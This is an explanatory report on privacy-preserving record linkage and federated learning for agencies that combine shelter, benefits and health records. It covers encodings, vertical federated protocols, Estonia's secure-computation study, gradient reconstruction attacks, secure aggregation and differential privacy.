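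Some researchers have tried flipping random bits in the filters to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what is released. Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *The use of differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage*, call this use "nonsensical". Differential privacy is meant to hide any one person's contribution to a statistic, but linkage has to pick out that person's records. In their tests, with a flip probability of 0.2, one common method still found more than 84% of the correct matches on average. At 0.5, where the privacy guarantee was strongest, it found none. With some combinations of fields, flipping bits helped the attacker, probably because it made the patterns more distinctive.

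Secure multi-party computation offers provable privacy. The agencies compare records together on encrypted data, and nobody receives a set of filters to attack. But the method is slow. Ziyad and colleagues cite a 2018 system that took more than eight hours to link two files of 10,000 records, with 21 machines for each file. At that rate of 100 million comparisons in eight hours, Calgary's 27.7 billion would take about three months. Newer machines would be faster, and agencies can skip most comparisons by first sorting records into groups of likely matches, but the method would still need much more computing power than one desktop computer.

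Armknecht and Schäfer propose replacing Bloom filters with SAUL, an encoding that gives each letter pair several random rows of bits and combines them so that unrelated names leave no visible pattern. At the recommended settings, neither their own attack nor the earlier similarity-based attack did better than guessing. SAUL encoded 100,000 records in about 14 seconds. On a European test file, it scored 97.7% on a measure that combines precision and recall, 1.3 points below ordinary Bloom filters. But they have no proof that it is secure, and it still reveals how similar two close records are. Another replacement, match-key encoding, lasted less than a year before researchers broke it.

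Ordinary Bloom filters are still widely used, including in a Brazilian project that linked the records of about 114 million people. But a city starting now has good reason to choose a newer encoding. Ziyad and colleagues recommend using one designed to avoid the known weaknesses rather than repairing an old one. Whichever encoding it chooses, the city should guard the encoded file as carefully as a list of names.

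## When each agency holds different facts about the same people

Federated averaging doesn't work on a vertical split. A housing office that records moves and a benefits office that records payments hold different columns, so their models have no shared parameters to average. They could train separate models and average the predictions, but this would miss some patterns that appear only in the combined data.

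### A pattern that neither office can find alone

Suppose a benefits office posts rent cheques to the address in its file. A cheque goes astray if someone moves without telling the office, or if a clerk changes the address of someone who hasn't moved. The housing office knows who moved, and the benefits office knows whose address it changed. (The example is invented.)

| Person | Housing office: moved? | Benefits office: address changed? | Fell behind on rent? |
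|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

People fall behind when exactly one of the two facts is true. Even if both offices know who fell behind, neither can predict it from its own fact alone. One of the two people who moved fell behind, and so did one of the two who stayed, so the housing office's model can do no better than assign everyone a 50% risk. The benefits office's model has the same problem, and averaging the two predictions still gives 50%. Someone with both facts about each person could get all four cases right.

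Few real patterns are this extreme. Debt and illness, for example, probably each raise the risk of homelessness, so a model trained on data about either one would have some value, and joining the two datasets would add less than in the extreme case.

### Training on encrypted values

Vertical federated learning trains one model on different facts that agencies hold about the same people, without combining those facts in one file. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017) proposes a protocol for two agencies and a coordinator, in which one agency also holds the outcome the model predicts.

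The protocol begins with private record linkage. Each agency encodes a client's name, birth date and other identifiers in a single Bloom filter, a code that is similar for similar names, and sends its filters to the coordinator. The coordinator compares every pair and treats the most similar ones as matches. It then tells each agency how to order its rows so that matching records share a row number. Clients without a match fill the remaining rows, and a list called the mask marks each matched row with a 1 and each filler row with a 0.

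| Row | Housing office's record | Benefits office's record | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopes | 1 |
| 2 | John Reed | Aisha Khan | 0 |
| 3 | Peter Novak | Peter Novak | 1 |

The coordinator encrypts the mask before sending it out. The housing office sees only its own column and three encrypted numbers, so it can't tell whether the benefits office has a file on John Reed. A little information does leak if one agency has more clients than the other. The coordinator then drops some unmatched rows from the longer file, and that agency learns that the dropped clients are not in the other file.

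Training uses an encryption method that allows some arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Writing E(u) for the encrypted form of u, anyone can calculate

E(u) + E(v) = E(u + v) and v × E(u) = E(uv)

without decrypting anything, although nobody can multiply two encrypted numbers together. Only the coordinator has the key for decryption.

The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about a person by a parameter, adds up the results to get a score, and turns the score into a probability. Each agency can work out its own part of the score, because the total is just the sum of the two parts. The exact gradient includes an exponential function, which this encryption can't handle, so Hardy and colleagues replaced it with an approximation. Person i contributes

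m_i × (¼ s_i − ½ y_i) × x_ij

to the gradient for parameter j. Here m_i is the mask, s_i is the score, y_i is +1 if the person had the outcome and −1 if not, and x_ij is the fact that the parameter multiplies.

Suppose Maria Lopez fell behind on rent, and the housing office's facts contribute 0.8 to her score while the benefits office's contribute −0.4. The housing office, which holds the outcome, calculates ¼ × 0.8 − ½ = −0.3, multiplies the encrypted mask by this number and sends the result to the benefits office. The benefits office calculates ¼ × (−0.4) = −0.1, multiplies the encrypted mask by that, and adds the two encrypted results to get an encrypted −0.4. It then multiplies this sum by each of its facts about her. If one fact has the value 2, her contribution to the gradient for that parameter is an encrypted −0.8.

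The benefits office adds up these contributions over a batch of rows. It sends the totals to the housing office, together with the encrypted −0.4 and the corresponding number for each of the other rows. The housing office uses these per-row numbers to calculate the gradient for its own parameters. The coordinator receives only the encrypted totals for the batch, decrypts them and adjusts the parameters slightly. In John Reed's row the mask is 0, so every product is an encrypted zero and his pairing with Aisha Khan has no effect on the model.

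On nine standard datasets, the approximation's accuracy and AUC were within 1.8 points of those of ordinary logistic regression. Encryption is a bigger drawback because it slows the calculation about a hundredfold, so one pass through millions of rows takes hours.

Logistic regression still can't solve the rent example. The scores of persons 1 and 4 always have the same sum as those of persons 2 and 3, so no choice of parameters puts 2 and 3 above a cut-off and 1 and 4 below it. The model would need an extra column containing the product of the two facts, which neither office can calculate alone. A neural network trained across the two offices could learn the pattern.

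### Who learns what

| Party | Can read | Cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Housing office (holds the outcome) | its own records, the model, the gradients | the benefits office's facts, the mask |
| Benefits office | its own records, the model, the gradients | the housing office's facts and outcomes, the mask |
| Coordinator | the Bloom filters, the mask, the model, the gradients | names, individual facts and outcomes |

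The coordinator learns how many clients the agencies share and which filters match. It could also try to recover names from the filters, so both agencies need to trust it.

Hardy and colleagues assume that all three parties follow the protocol and don't conspire. If the coordinator and the housing office conspired, they could decrypt the −0.4 in Maria Lopez's row, subtract the housing office's −0.3, and learn the benefits office's part of her score. They could do this for every matched client.

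Even honest parties can learn something from a small batch. The coordinator shares the updated model after each batch, so the agencies can work out the gradient. If it is zero, the batch probably has no clients in common. If only one client in the batch matches, the gradient reveals that person's outcome. If 1% of rows are true matches, about three-quarters of batches of 100 rows contain at most one match, compared with about one in 2,000 batches of 1,000 rows. Agencies with few shared clients therefore need large batches. The coordinator knows the number of matches, so it can calculate this risk beforehand and refuse to start.

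### Linkage without a linked dataset

*Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin et al., 2025) describes the method as private record linkage followed by training. A city that wants to combine shelter, hospital and benefit records therefore still has to identify which records belong to the same person. The Calgary researchers' claim that federated learning avoids direct linkage holds only for a horizontal split, and even there the labels are less reliable when people use several shelters.

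The agencies avoid the privacy risks of a linked dataset because nobody holds a file with both sets of facts. But they still have to clean names, agree on formats and check matches.

Predictions also require linkage. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which the coordinator sends a client's identifier to both parties, each calculates its part of the score, and the coordinator adds the parts together. If the housing office asks for a prediction about a client, the benefits office has to look that person up, and may learn that the person is a client of the housing office. If an office contributes only one fact, anyone who knows the model's parameters and sees that office's part of the score can also work out the fact.

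### Wrong and missed matches

A wrong match attaches one person's benefit payments to another person's housing record. Hardy and colleagues studied how much such errors change the model, treating each one as a swap between two people. Under certain assumptions about the data, they proved that the relative change in the parameters is at most

(ξT²/n) × (1 + cρ)

where n is the number of people, T is the number of swaps, ξ measures how different the swapped facts are, and c depends on the data and the model. The last term, ρ, is the share of swaps between people with different outcomes.

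Swapping records between people with different outcomes does more damage than swapping them between people with the same outcome. Suppose two people became homeless, and one had six hospital visits and the other had two. If the matching swaps their hospital records, each person's visits are paired with the other's housing facts, but people who became homeless still have eight visits in total. If it instead swaps the six-visit record with that of someone who stayed housed and had no visits, it adds false evidence to the training data that hospital visits protect people from homelessness.

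The bound is reassuring only when errors are very rare. In a file of 160,000 people, matching 1% of them wrongly would take at least 800 swaps. With ξ = 1, ξT²/n would be at least 4, so the bound would allow the parameters to change by 400% or more.

Errors at that rate made almost no difference in a test on a loan dataset of about 160,000 people. The researchers split its 12 columns between two parties and added invented names and birth dates, some with typing errors or gaps. The protocol matched about 1% of people wrongly, but the resulting model's accuracy and AUC were within 0.1 points of those of a logistic regression trained centrally on perfectly linked data. The model did equally well whether the parties had all their clients in common or only a third, probably because such a simple model doesn't need many examples. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on one party's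 columns alone, so it doesn't show how much the second party's facts helped.

The errors in that test came from random typing mistakes. People who choose to give different agencies different names may also differ in their risk of long-term homelessness. If the protocol misses their match, it gives them a mask of 0, and the model learns nothing from their records. Hardy and colleagues cite a census operation in which matching on exact identifiers would have missed 25% of the true matches. If the missing quarter includes many of the people who move most often, the model could predict poorly for them even if its overall accuracy looks fine.

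A wrong match also matters more in daily use than in training. One mismatched record among 160,000 hardly changes the model during training, but a wrong match during prediction gives a client a risk score based on a stranger's payments.

### Matching on a shared number

If both agencies record the same identity number, they can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common and hides the rest. Simply exchanging scrambled numbers wouldn't be safe, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values. An agency could scramble them all and look up every code it receives.

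Yang, Chai and colleagues describe a safer version based on blind signatures, in which one party signs a number without seeing it. Suppose a shelter creates an RSA key pair with a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. All arithmetic is modulo a large public number, and raising a value to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original value.

The benefits office turns a client's identity number into a code h, picks a random number r, and sends the shelter h × r^e. The shelter can't recover h from this without knowing r. It raises the value to the power d and returns

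(h × r^e)^d = h^d × r

The benefits office divides by r, which leaves h^d, the shelter's signature on the code. The shelter also sends signatures for its own clients, and the benefits office looks for signatures that appear in both sets. The office can't produce signatures without the shelter, so it can't test all billion numbers on its own.

This protects the clients whom only one agency knows. But the benefits office learns which of its clients use the shelter, and if the two agencies then line up their records for training, the shelter learns which of its clients receive benefits. The encrypted mask in Hardy and colleagues' protocol hides this information from the agencies, but it requires a coordinator and more computing. The benefits office could also cheat by adding the ID numbers of people who are not its clients to find out whether they use the shelter.

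As with ordinary scrambled names, one mistyped digit hides a match.

### How often exact matching is possible

Most research on vertical federated learning assumes that all parties hold records on exactly the same people and can match them without error. Wu, Qin and colleagues tested how often this assumption holds, using 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. They drew 1,000 databases at random, compared every pair, and repeated this ten times. The table covers the pairs that were connected, directly or through other databases.

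| What the two databases share | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| No column | 25.4% |
| A column, but no identical entries | 70.9% |
| Some identical entries | 3.5% |
| All entries | 0.2% |

These figures are a poor guide to how likely a city's agencies are to have clients in common. The databases cover subjects such as sport, finance and clinical research, and nobody chose the pairs because they describe the same population. A shelter and a benefits office in one city are far more likely to share clients. But they would almost never have exactly the same clients, so the usual assumption is wrong for agencies too.

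*A Coupled Design of Exploiting Record Similarity for Practical Vertical Federated Learning* (Wu, Li and He, 2021) provides better evidence from a review of 11 completed projects of the German Record Linkage Center, most of them about employment. Eight had no shared identity number and relied on details such as names, addresses and birth dates. A linkage centre probably attracts the harder cases, because agencies with a common number need less help. But Calgary's shelters had no common number either, so private set intersection would not have been enough there.

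### Using near matches

The simplest way to handle inexact identifiers is to pair each record with its closest counterpart, as Hardy and colleagues do. FedSim, a method by Wu, Li and He, instead links each record to many similar ones, typically 50 or 100, and the model learns how much weight to give each.

FedSim builds on split learning, which trains a neural network across several parties. Each party runs its own columns through the first layers of the network and sends the resulting numbers to the party that holds the outcomes. That party runs the remaining layers, measures the error, and sends back the gradients the others need to adjust their layers. The network can learn patterns that combine facts from different parties and that logistic regression can't learn, such as the exactly-one-of-two pattern in the rent example.

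In one test, the researchers predicted Beijing house prices using sales records from one source and Airbnb rentals from another, with location as the only link. The typical error was 58.3 with the sales records alone and 58.5 when each house was linked to the nearest rental, so one-to-one linkage did not help. FedSim reduced the error to 42.1 by using several nearby rentals for each house, which together give a good idea of what an area is worth.

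FedSim's advantage depends on similar identifiers belonging to similar records. Neighbouring houses often have similar prices, but Mr Smith's hospital visits don't help predict Mr Smyth's. When the researchers gave records random identifiers, accuracy was 92.2% with one-to-one linkage, 92.8% when FedSim linked each record to 30 others, and 87.8% when it linked each to 50. They argue that the method suits names and birth dates too, since records with more details in common are more likely to belong to the same person. That is a much better reason to include the certainty of each match in the model's input than to add dozens of other people's records, so agencies that match people by name would probably gain less than the house-price test suggests.

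Sharing the similarities also creates a new privacy risk, because they can help an attacker guess identifiers. Wu, Li and He add random noise to the similarities and calculate that one particular attack on 19,479 records would be expected to reveal fewer than one. But this noise gives almost no guarantee under differential privacy, which covers every possible attack, and they acknowledge that cleverer attacks may work.

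Inexact matching gets harder with more agencies. If a client's match at each of five other agencies has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time. *Federated Transformer* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to as many as 50 parties. Its model is trained to ignore records whose identifiers are too far apart, and the parties don't have to send each other similarities during training. In a test with 50 parties, it was up to 46% more accurate than earlier methods. But it still starts with private record linkage to find the candidates for each match.

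None of these methods work for two agencies that have no identifying details in common. Wu, Qin and colleagues found no existing vertical method for that case.

### Estonia's tax and education records

Secure multiparty computation, which can compare encrypted names, also lets agencies join and analyse whole records without showing them to anyone. One common technique splits every number into random-looking shares. Three organisations could hold a salary of €900 as 412, 155 and 333, and another of €1,100 as 208, 671 and 221. Each organisation adds its two shares, giving 620, 826 and 554, and only the sum of all three results reveals the total of €2,000. Real systems draw shares from a huge range that wraps around, so a single share gives no clue to the salary. The method is slow because multiplying or comparing hidden numbers takes many messages between the organisations.

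Unlike federated learning, this method moves records out of the agencies, though only as shares. It also produces a linked table, which nobody can read unless the organisations combine their shares.

Estonia used the method in 2015 to find out whether students who take jobs are more likely to drop out. Universities suspected that technology companies were hiring their computing students too early, since 43% of those who enrolled between 2006 and 2012 had quit by the end of that period. The Ministry of Education and Research supplied 623,361 education records and the tax board supplied 10,495,760 tax records (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, *Students and Taxes*, 2016). Two government IT bodies and Cybernetica, the company that made the software, each held one set of shares. The statisticians could send queries but received only summary results.

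Preparing the data took 384 hours and 35 minutes of computing, or 16 days. Joining the two tables took just over four hours, adding up each person's monthly income took 222, and lining up salaries with years of study took 141. A laboratory run on a larger artificial dataset had taken only 60 hours, partly because its servers were connected by a fast local network instead of the internet. The researchers thought they could make the two slowest steps up to ten times faster.

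Mistakes caused long delays because nobody could look at the data. At first, the software treated a missing type of income as a missing total, so most students appeared to earn nothing. Correcting this lost six days of computing, and an analyst then lost another eight by running the old version of the program by mistake. A third error mixed up the codes for students who had quit, had graduated or were still enrolled. The graphs looked plausible, so the statisticians noticed very late and couldn't correct every graph before the organisations shut the servers down on the agreed date. The servers also needed about 25 restarts, each of which could take a working day because three organisations had to act. Data preparation began after the March import and wasn't finished until mid-June.

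In an unusually favourable decision, Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate found that the study would not process personal data and so needed no permission. Lawyers at the University of Göttingen later agreed, but warned that each new study would need its own check that the results didn't identify anyone. Persuading the inspectorate and the agencies still took several months, and the finance ministry's IT centre reviewed the software's source code before allowing its use. The centre lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on earlier review by other researchers.

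This protection did not cover the selection of students. To avoid loading the whole population's tax records, the education ministry sent the tax board a readable list of the students' identity numbers. The agencies signed a separate contract for this ordinary sharing of personal data. The researchers could have selected the students under encryption but judged the project difficult enough already.

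The statisticians also ran the study with a more conventional method, k-anonymity, which removes or groups records until each person looks the same as several others. They required groups of at least three people with the same education details. This removed 10% to 30% of the sample, and estimates of how many students worked were off by 4% to 13%. Applying the rule to the tax data would have removed 84% to 97%. The statisticians' own account, *Using k-anonymization for registry data* (Anspal, Kaska and Seppo, 2017), also presents secure computation as a way to use confidential data without losing information.

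With the full data, the study found that bachelor's students in computing worked no more than other students, which counts against the universities' suspicion. Master's students in computing did work more.

The study showed that agencies can join millions of real records without giving anyone a readable linked dataset, which is encouraging for a city interested in prediction. But its results were averages, counts and graphs. The team had added logistic regression to the software but ran out of time to use it, so the study didn't test training a predictive model.

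### A shared service for statistical offices

The Estonian agencies had to review software, negotiate contracts and set up servers for a single study. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, wants to spread that effort over many studies. Its JOCONDE project, which ran from April 2024 to March 2026, designed a shared service for calculations on confidential data from several organisations. *JOCONDE MPCaaS*, a set of slides about the project, calls it wasteful to start from scratch for every pilot.

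According to Eurostat, the design combines secure multiparty computation with trusted hardware, which keeps data in a protected part of a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. Every organisation involved must approve each calculation in advance, including what it will reveal and to whom. Cybernetica, which carried out the project for Eurostat, reports that it produced a full specification and a small working prototype. The real system is left for future projects to build, so there are no figures yet for its speed or cost in regular use.

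According to the project's legal analysis, the system supports compliance with EU data protection law. That conclusion is more cautious than the Estonian inspectorate's view that no personal data were processed, and it suggests that agencies should not expect encryption to exempt them from the rules.

The planned uses are statistical, such as the examples Ricciato gives in *Multi-Party Secure Private Computing and Quality* of counting people who are registered in two countries and linking a survey to administrative records. A city might use such a service to fit a model, because the model's parameters describe a population. But a service that releases only statistics couldn't give a caseworker a risk score for a named client.

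## What model updates reveal, and how to protect them

Each agency calculates its model update from individual records, and someone who receives the update can sometimes reconstruct those records from it. Taib and colleagues say that federated learning keeps the records confidential because they stay at the agency, but keeping them there doesn't prevent this kind of reconstruction. The Calgary simulation used plain federated averaging, in which the coordinator can read every agency's update.

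### Recovering a record by division

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b

The x's are the facts, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. Let s be the rate at which the loss rises as z rises. If w_1 goes up by a tiny amount, z goes up by x_1 times that amount. If b goes up by a tiny amount, z goes up by exactly that amount. The gradients are therefore

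gradient for w_1 = s × x_1

gradient for b = s

and dividing the first by the second gives x_1. The same division recovers every other fact, and the coordinator doesn't need to know s.

Suppose a shelter takes one training step on a single client, who has 28 nights and 3 episodes, and s is −0.4. The gradients for the two weights are −11.2 and −1.2, and the gradient for the bias is −0.4. Dividing gives 28 and 3. The division fails only if s is zero, which happens when a neuron is switched off for that client. (In many networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever z is negative.)

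With more clients in the batch, the gradient is an average and the division gives a mixture. If the shelter adds a second client with 2 nights, for whom s is −0.1, the result is

(−11.2 − 0.2) / (−0.4 − 0.1) = 22.8 nights

which is neither client's figure. In a batch of thousands, each person is usually a small part of the mixture. But different neurons switch on for different clients, and if a neuron switches on for only one client in the batch, the division still gives that client's exact record. This is more likely to happen to someone with an unusual history.

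Many local steps make the calculation harder still, because s changes for each client after every step and the coordinator sees only the total change at the end. But the extra steps protect clients only when the facts of several clients are mixed together. If a shelter trained on one client with ordinary gradient steps, each step would add another multiple of the same facts, and the division would still work.

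Someone who knows enough about a person may recognise them in a recovered record by an unusual combination of facts, even though the record has no name attached. The same risk exists with a linked dataset.

### Reconstruction from tables

An attacker who can't find a neuron that responds to only one client can try gradient matching. The attacker invents records, calculates the update they would produce, and adjusts them until that update matches the real one. Vero, Balunović and colleagues (2022) tested this in *TabLeak* on the kind of tables agencies hold. Their attacker is a coordinator that follows the rules but studies the updates it receives.

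They repeated the matching from many starting guesses and took the median result for each fact. The table shows how much of a US census dataset they recovered from a small neural network, assuming the attacker already knew the outcomes. The guesses in the last column come from the real distribution of each fact, which most attackers wouldn't know.

| Records in the batch | Facts correctly recovered | Facts correctly guessed without the update |
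|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% |
| 16 | 89.9% | 55.1% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 73.4% | 59.0% |
| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% |

The attack's advantage over guessing shrinks from 41 points to 10 as the batch grows. But the attacker can tell which facts to trust, because the repeated attempts tend to agree on the correct ones. Even with 128 records, the quarter of facts with the most agreement were more than 93% correct. Some of these were probably easy to guess without the update. For example, most people in a US census file were born in the United States.

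The attacker recovered 73.7% of the facts even after an agency with 32 records had trained locally for ten passes, or 40 steps. An older attack designed for images did no better than guessing after the same training, so an agency that had tested only that attack would have wrongly concluded that its records were safe. Attacks on images have also improved. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) describes one that simulates the agency's local training and in some settings recovers more than half of the images, compared with 10% for earlier methods.

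A simpler model can reveal much less about its training records. With 32 records in a batch, the attack recovered 89.6% of the facts from a larger network but only 44.5% from a logistic regression, which is worse than guessing. A logistic regression has about one parameter per fact, so its gradient contains far too few numbers to determine 32 records. An agency that can accept a simpler model therefore gets a good deal of protection from that choice alone, as long as it doesn't train on tiny batches.

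Calgary's shelters would be harder to attack than the agencies in these tests, because each shelter had hundreds or thousands of clients and made 15 training passes per round. The smallest shelter would be the most exposed, and small agencies also usually gain the most from federated learning.

### How realistic the attacks are

Several recent reviews conclude that researchers have exaggerated the danger. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, call the attacks "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They found that gradient matching works only early in training and that simple changes to an update, such as rounding its numbers, can defeat it. Early updates remain a risk, however, because a coordinator can save those from the first few rounds. Vero and colleagues' attack also weakened during training, but it still recovered 74.5% of the facts after ten passes.

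In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three families of attack on images. They consider gradient matching the most practical, but its results were poor, and ordinary federated averaging with several local steps resisted it. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the upper limit on the attacker's error grows with the square root of the batch size. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger error, but in their experiments the error also grew with batch size. They advise agencies to use large batches and several local steps, and to check each model they receive for tampering.

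Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that most modern image models resist gradient matching even when the update comes from a single image. One model leaked part of an image, but adding a second image to the batch reduced the result to noise. Several of these researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in the result, though they published their code. They leave open whether the finding applies to tabular data. A small network trained on shelter records is much more similar to the networks Vero and colleagues attacked than to a modern image model.

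A cheating coordinator can recover far more than an honest one, though all three reviews place less emphasis on this case. Such a coordinator can replace the shared model with one designed to expose records. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so each neuron switches on at a different cut-off.

Suppose the weights pick out the number of nights. One neuron switches on for clients with more than 10 nights, and the next for clients with more than 20. After some rescaling, the coordinator subtracts the second neuron's gradients from the first's. This cancels the contributions of clients with more than 20 nights and leaves only those of clients with 11 to 20. If there is only one such client, division gives that client's whole record. If there are several, the coordinator sets finer cut-offs in the next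 round. By comparing the two rounds, it can also check whether it has isolated a single person, and therefore which records are genuine.

In 11 rounds, Diana and colleagues recovered all 2,048 records in a sample of California census data, including each person's income. The agency in this test took one training step per round using all its records, so a large batch gave no protection. They then repeated the attack on an agency that had 1,024 records and trained for longer. The table shows how many records they recovered after 30 rounds.

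| Local passes per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 803 | 804 |
| 2 | 419 | 647 | 863 |
| 3 | 324 | 521 | 761 |
| 5 | 259 | 403 | 547 |

More passes over the data generally made the agency's records harder to recover, but larger batches mostly made them easier to recover, probably because the agency then takes fewer steps in each pass. The batch size result is the opposite of the usual advice for gradient matching. Even in the safest case tested, the attacker recovered a quarter of the records, though the attack also produced some false ones. The researchers did not test 15 passes, the number used in Calgary.

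Du, Guo and their colleagues think such attacks are impractical because the agencies can detect them. A first layer in which every neuron has the same weights would look odd to an expert. But many shelters have no technical staff, so they would depend on software that inspects each model automatically and on choosing a coordinator they trust.

Doubt about the size of the risk can be enough to stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health care providers trained a model to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that one provider might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model parameters, and the project was not extended.

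### Testing whether someone was in the data

In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether an agency used it to train a model. Stock and colleagues list this attack among the risks of machine learning in general. A model usually fits its training records better than new ones, so an unusually accurate prediction for a record suggests that it was in the training data.

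The attack also works on a model trained centrally on a linked dataset, so it is not a reason to prefer linkage. Federated training does give attackers more information, because every agency receives a new version of the model in each round. A coordinator that can read each agency's update may also be able to tell which agency had the record.

The harm depends on what membership in the training data reveals. If a clinic trains a model only on patients with HIV, using their age, weight and blood pressure, anyone who knows those facts about a neighbour could test whether the neighbour has HIV. The Calgary model is less worrying because its inputs are nights spent in shelters, so an attacker would already have to know about someone's shelter stays to run the test.

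Stock and colleagues also warn of property inference, in which the attacker learns something about an agency's clients as a group, such as how many are long-term users. They point out that any participant can attempt these attacks. A trustworthy coordinator, such as a national statistical office, therefore doesn't prevent one agency from spying on another.

### Hiding each update inside a sum

Adding more agencies doesn't protect anyone if the coordinator can read each update separately. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) makes this point about a simulated group of six hospitals. The attack it studies uses only one hospital's gradient from one round, so the number of other hospitals makes no difference.

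Secure aggregation hides each agency's update from the coordinator. The coordinator needs only the sum of the updates, so the agencies add random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total. In the earlier example of federated averaging, each of the three agencies multiplies its parameter value by its number of records, which gives 800, 150 and 20. Each pair of agencies then agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its result and the other subtracts from its own.

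| Agency | True value | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | +417 | +268 | | 1,485 |
| B | 150 | −417 | | +731 | 464 |
| C | 20 | | −268 | −731 | −979 |
| Sum | 970 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 970 |

The coordinator divides 970 by the 1,400 records and gets 0.693, the same average as before. It learns nothing about agency B from the number 464, because a different pair of masks could have turned any value into 464. Real masks wrap around, like the shares in the Estonian study. The agencies can use a standard cryptographic key exchange to agree on their masks through the coordinator without revealing them to it.

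If an agency's connection fails after the others have added their masks, the masks no longer cancel, so the system needs a way to recover. Hiding the updates also makes mistakes harder to find. If one shelter records stays in weeks while the others use nights, the coordinator can't see whose update looks wrong.

Secure aggregation doesn't protect two agencies from each other if they are the only ones taking part. A can work out the sum, 950, from the shared average and the total number of records, then subtract its own 800 to get B's 150. The two Swedish health care providers were in this position, as were the hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg. With three agencies, any two can combine their numbers to expose the third's, and a charity that runs two of the three shelters can do this alone. In a group of eight independent shelters, seven would have to combine their numbers to expose the eighth's.

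The sum can also leak information. If every agency takes one step per round, the sum is the gradient for all their records together. A neuron that switches on for only one client in the city still reveals that client's record, although the coordinator can't tell which agency it came from. Diana and colleagues' attack separates records within a total, so in principle a cheating coordinator could also use it on the sum, though it would need more rounds. Secure aggregation doesn't protect against membership inference on the finished model, because everyone receives that model.

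### Limiting the influence of one record

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from a result, whatever method they use. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set Z of possible results,

P[M(D) in Z] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in Z] + δ

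The number ε, called the privacy bound, limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions, often one in 100,000. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's record was in the data. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can raise this estimate to at most 52% if ε is 0.1, 73% if ε is 1, and 95% if ε is 2.85.

Agencies can achieve differential privacy by clipping gradients and adding noise. In each training step, an agency calculates a separate gradient for each record and scales it down if its length exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing one record then changes the sum of the gradients by at most 1. The agency adds enough random noise to this sum to hide a change of that size. Each step adds to the privacy loss, so ε, which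 bounds the total loss, grows as training continues.

The noise makes the model less accurate. Pfohl, Dai and Heller (2019), in *Federated and Differentially Private Learning for Electronic Health Records*, measured how much accuracy fell, using about 65,500 admissions to 31 hospitals. They trained models centrally to predict which patients would stay longer than a week and which would die in hospital.

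| Prediction | AUC without differential privacy | AUC with ε of about 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay of more than a week | 0.763 | 0.73 |
| Death in hospital | 0.876 | 0.832 |

They call these losses relatively minor, but the losses are larger than some of the gains from training together. The best shared model raised AUC over isolated training by only 0.027 at the English blood donation centres and 0.013 at the three American health systems. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a large agency that needs formal privacy could well do better by training alone without noise and not sharing the model.

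Federated training with differential privacy did worse. Pfohl and colleagues found that it often gave both a poor AUC and a poor privacy bound, even after they chose settings for each hospital. One likely reason is that each hospital draws its training batches from only its own records. A random batch of 100 is 5% of a hospital's 2,000 admissions but only about 0.15% of the pooled admissions, and the less often training uses a record, the less noise is needed to protect it. The researchers think further experiments might find workable settings, but every trial on real records also weakens the privacy guarantee, and published values of ε often don't count this loss.

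Liu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, are more optimistic because they assume that an agency has to protect its records even when it trains alone, for example because outsiders will see the model. Isolated training then requires noise too, and federated learning has the advantage that independent noise partly cancels when the coordinator averages the updates. With eight agencies of equal size, the average has only about 35% as much noise as each separate update. On a dataset of vehicle sensor readings, federated averaging was less accurate than isolated training without privacy protection but more accurate with it.

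Secure aggregation can reduce the noise further. If the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates, each agency can add a small share of the noise, as long as the shares together are enough to hide one record.

Adding noise without a formal privacy guarantee reduces accuracy much less than adding it with one. Vero and colleagues added a little noise to the gradients without clipping them, which cut the share of facts recovered from batches of 32 from 79.3% to 58.0%, no better than guessing. The model's accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.4%. For an agency worried mainly about a curious coordinator, this looks like a good trade-off. But attacks have improved before, and without clipping there is no limit on what a better one could recover.

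### When one person has many records

The privacy guarantee in these studies covers one record, but an agency's clients often have several. Pfohl and colleagues counted each hospital admission as a record, so a patient with five admissions had weaker protection than a patient with one. Liu and colleagues assume that each person has only one record across all the institutions, as when every pupil attends one school, and acknowledge that protecting people with several records is harder.

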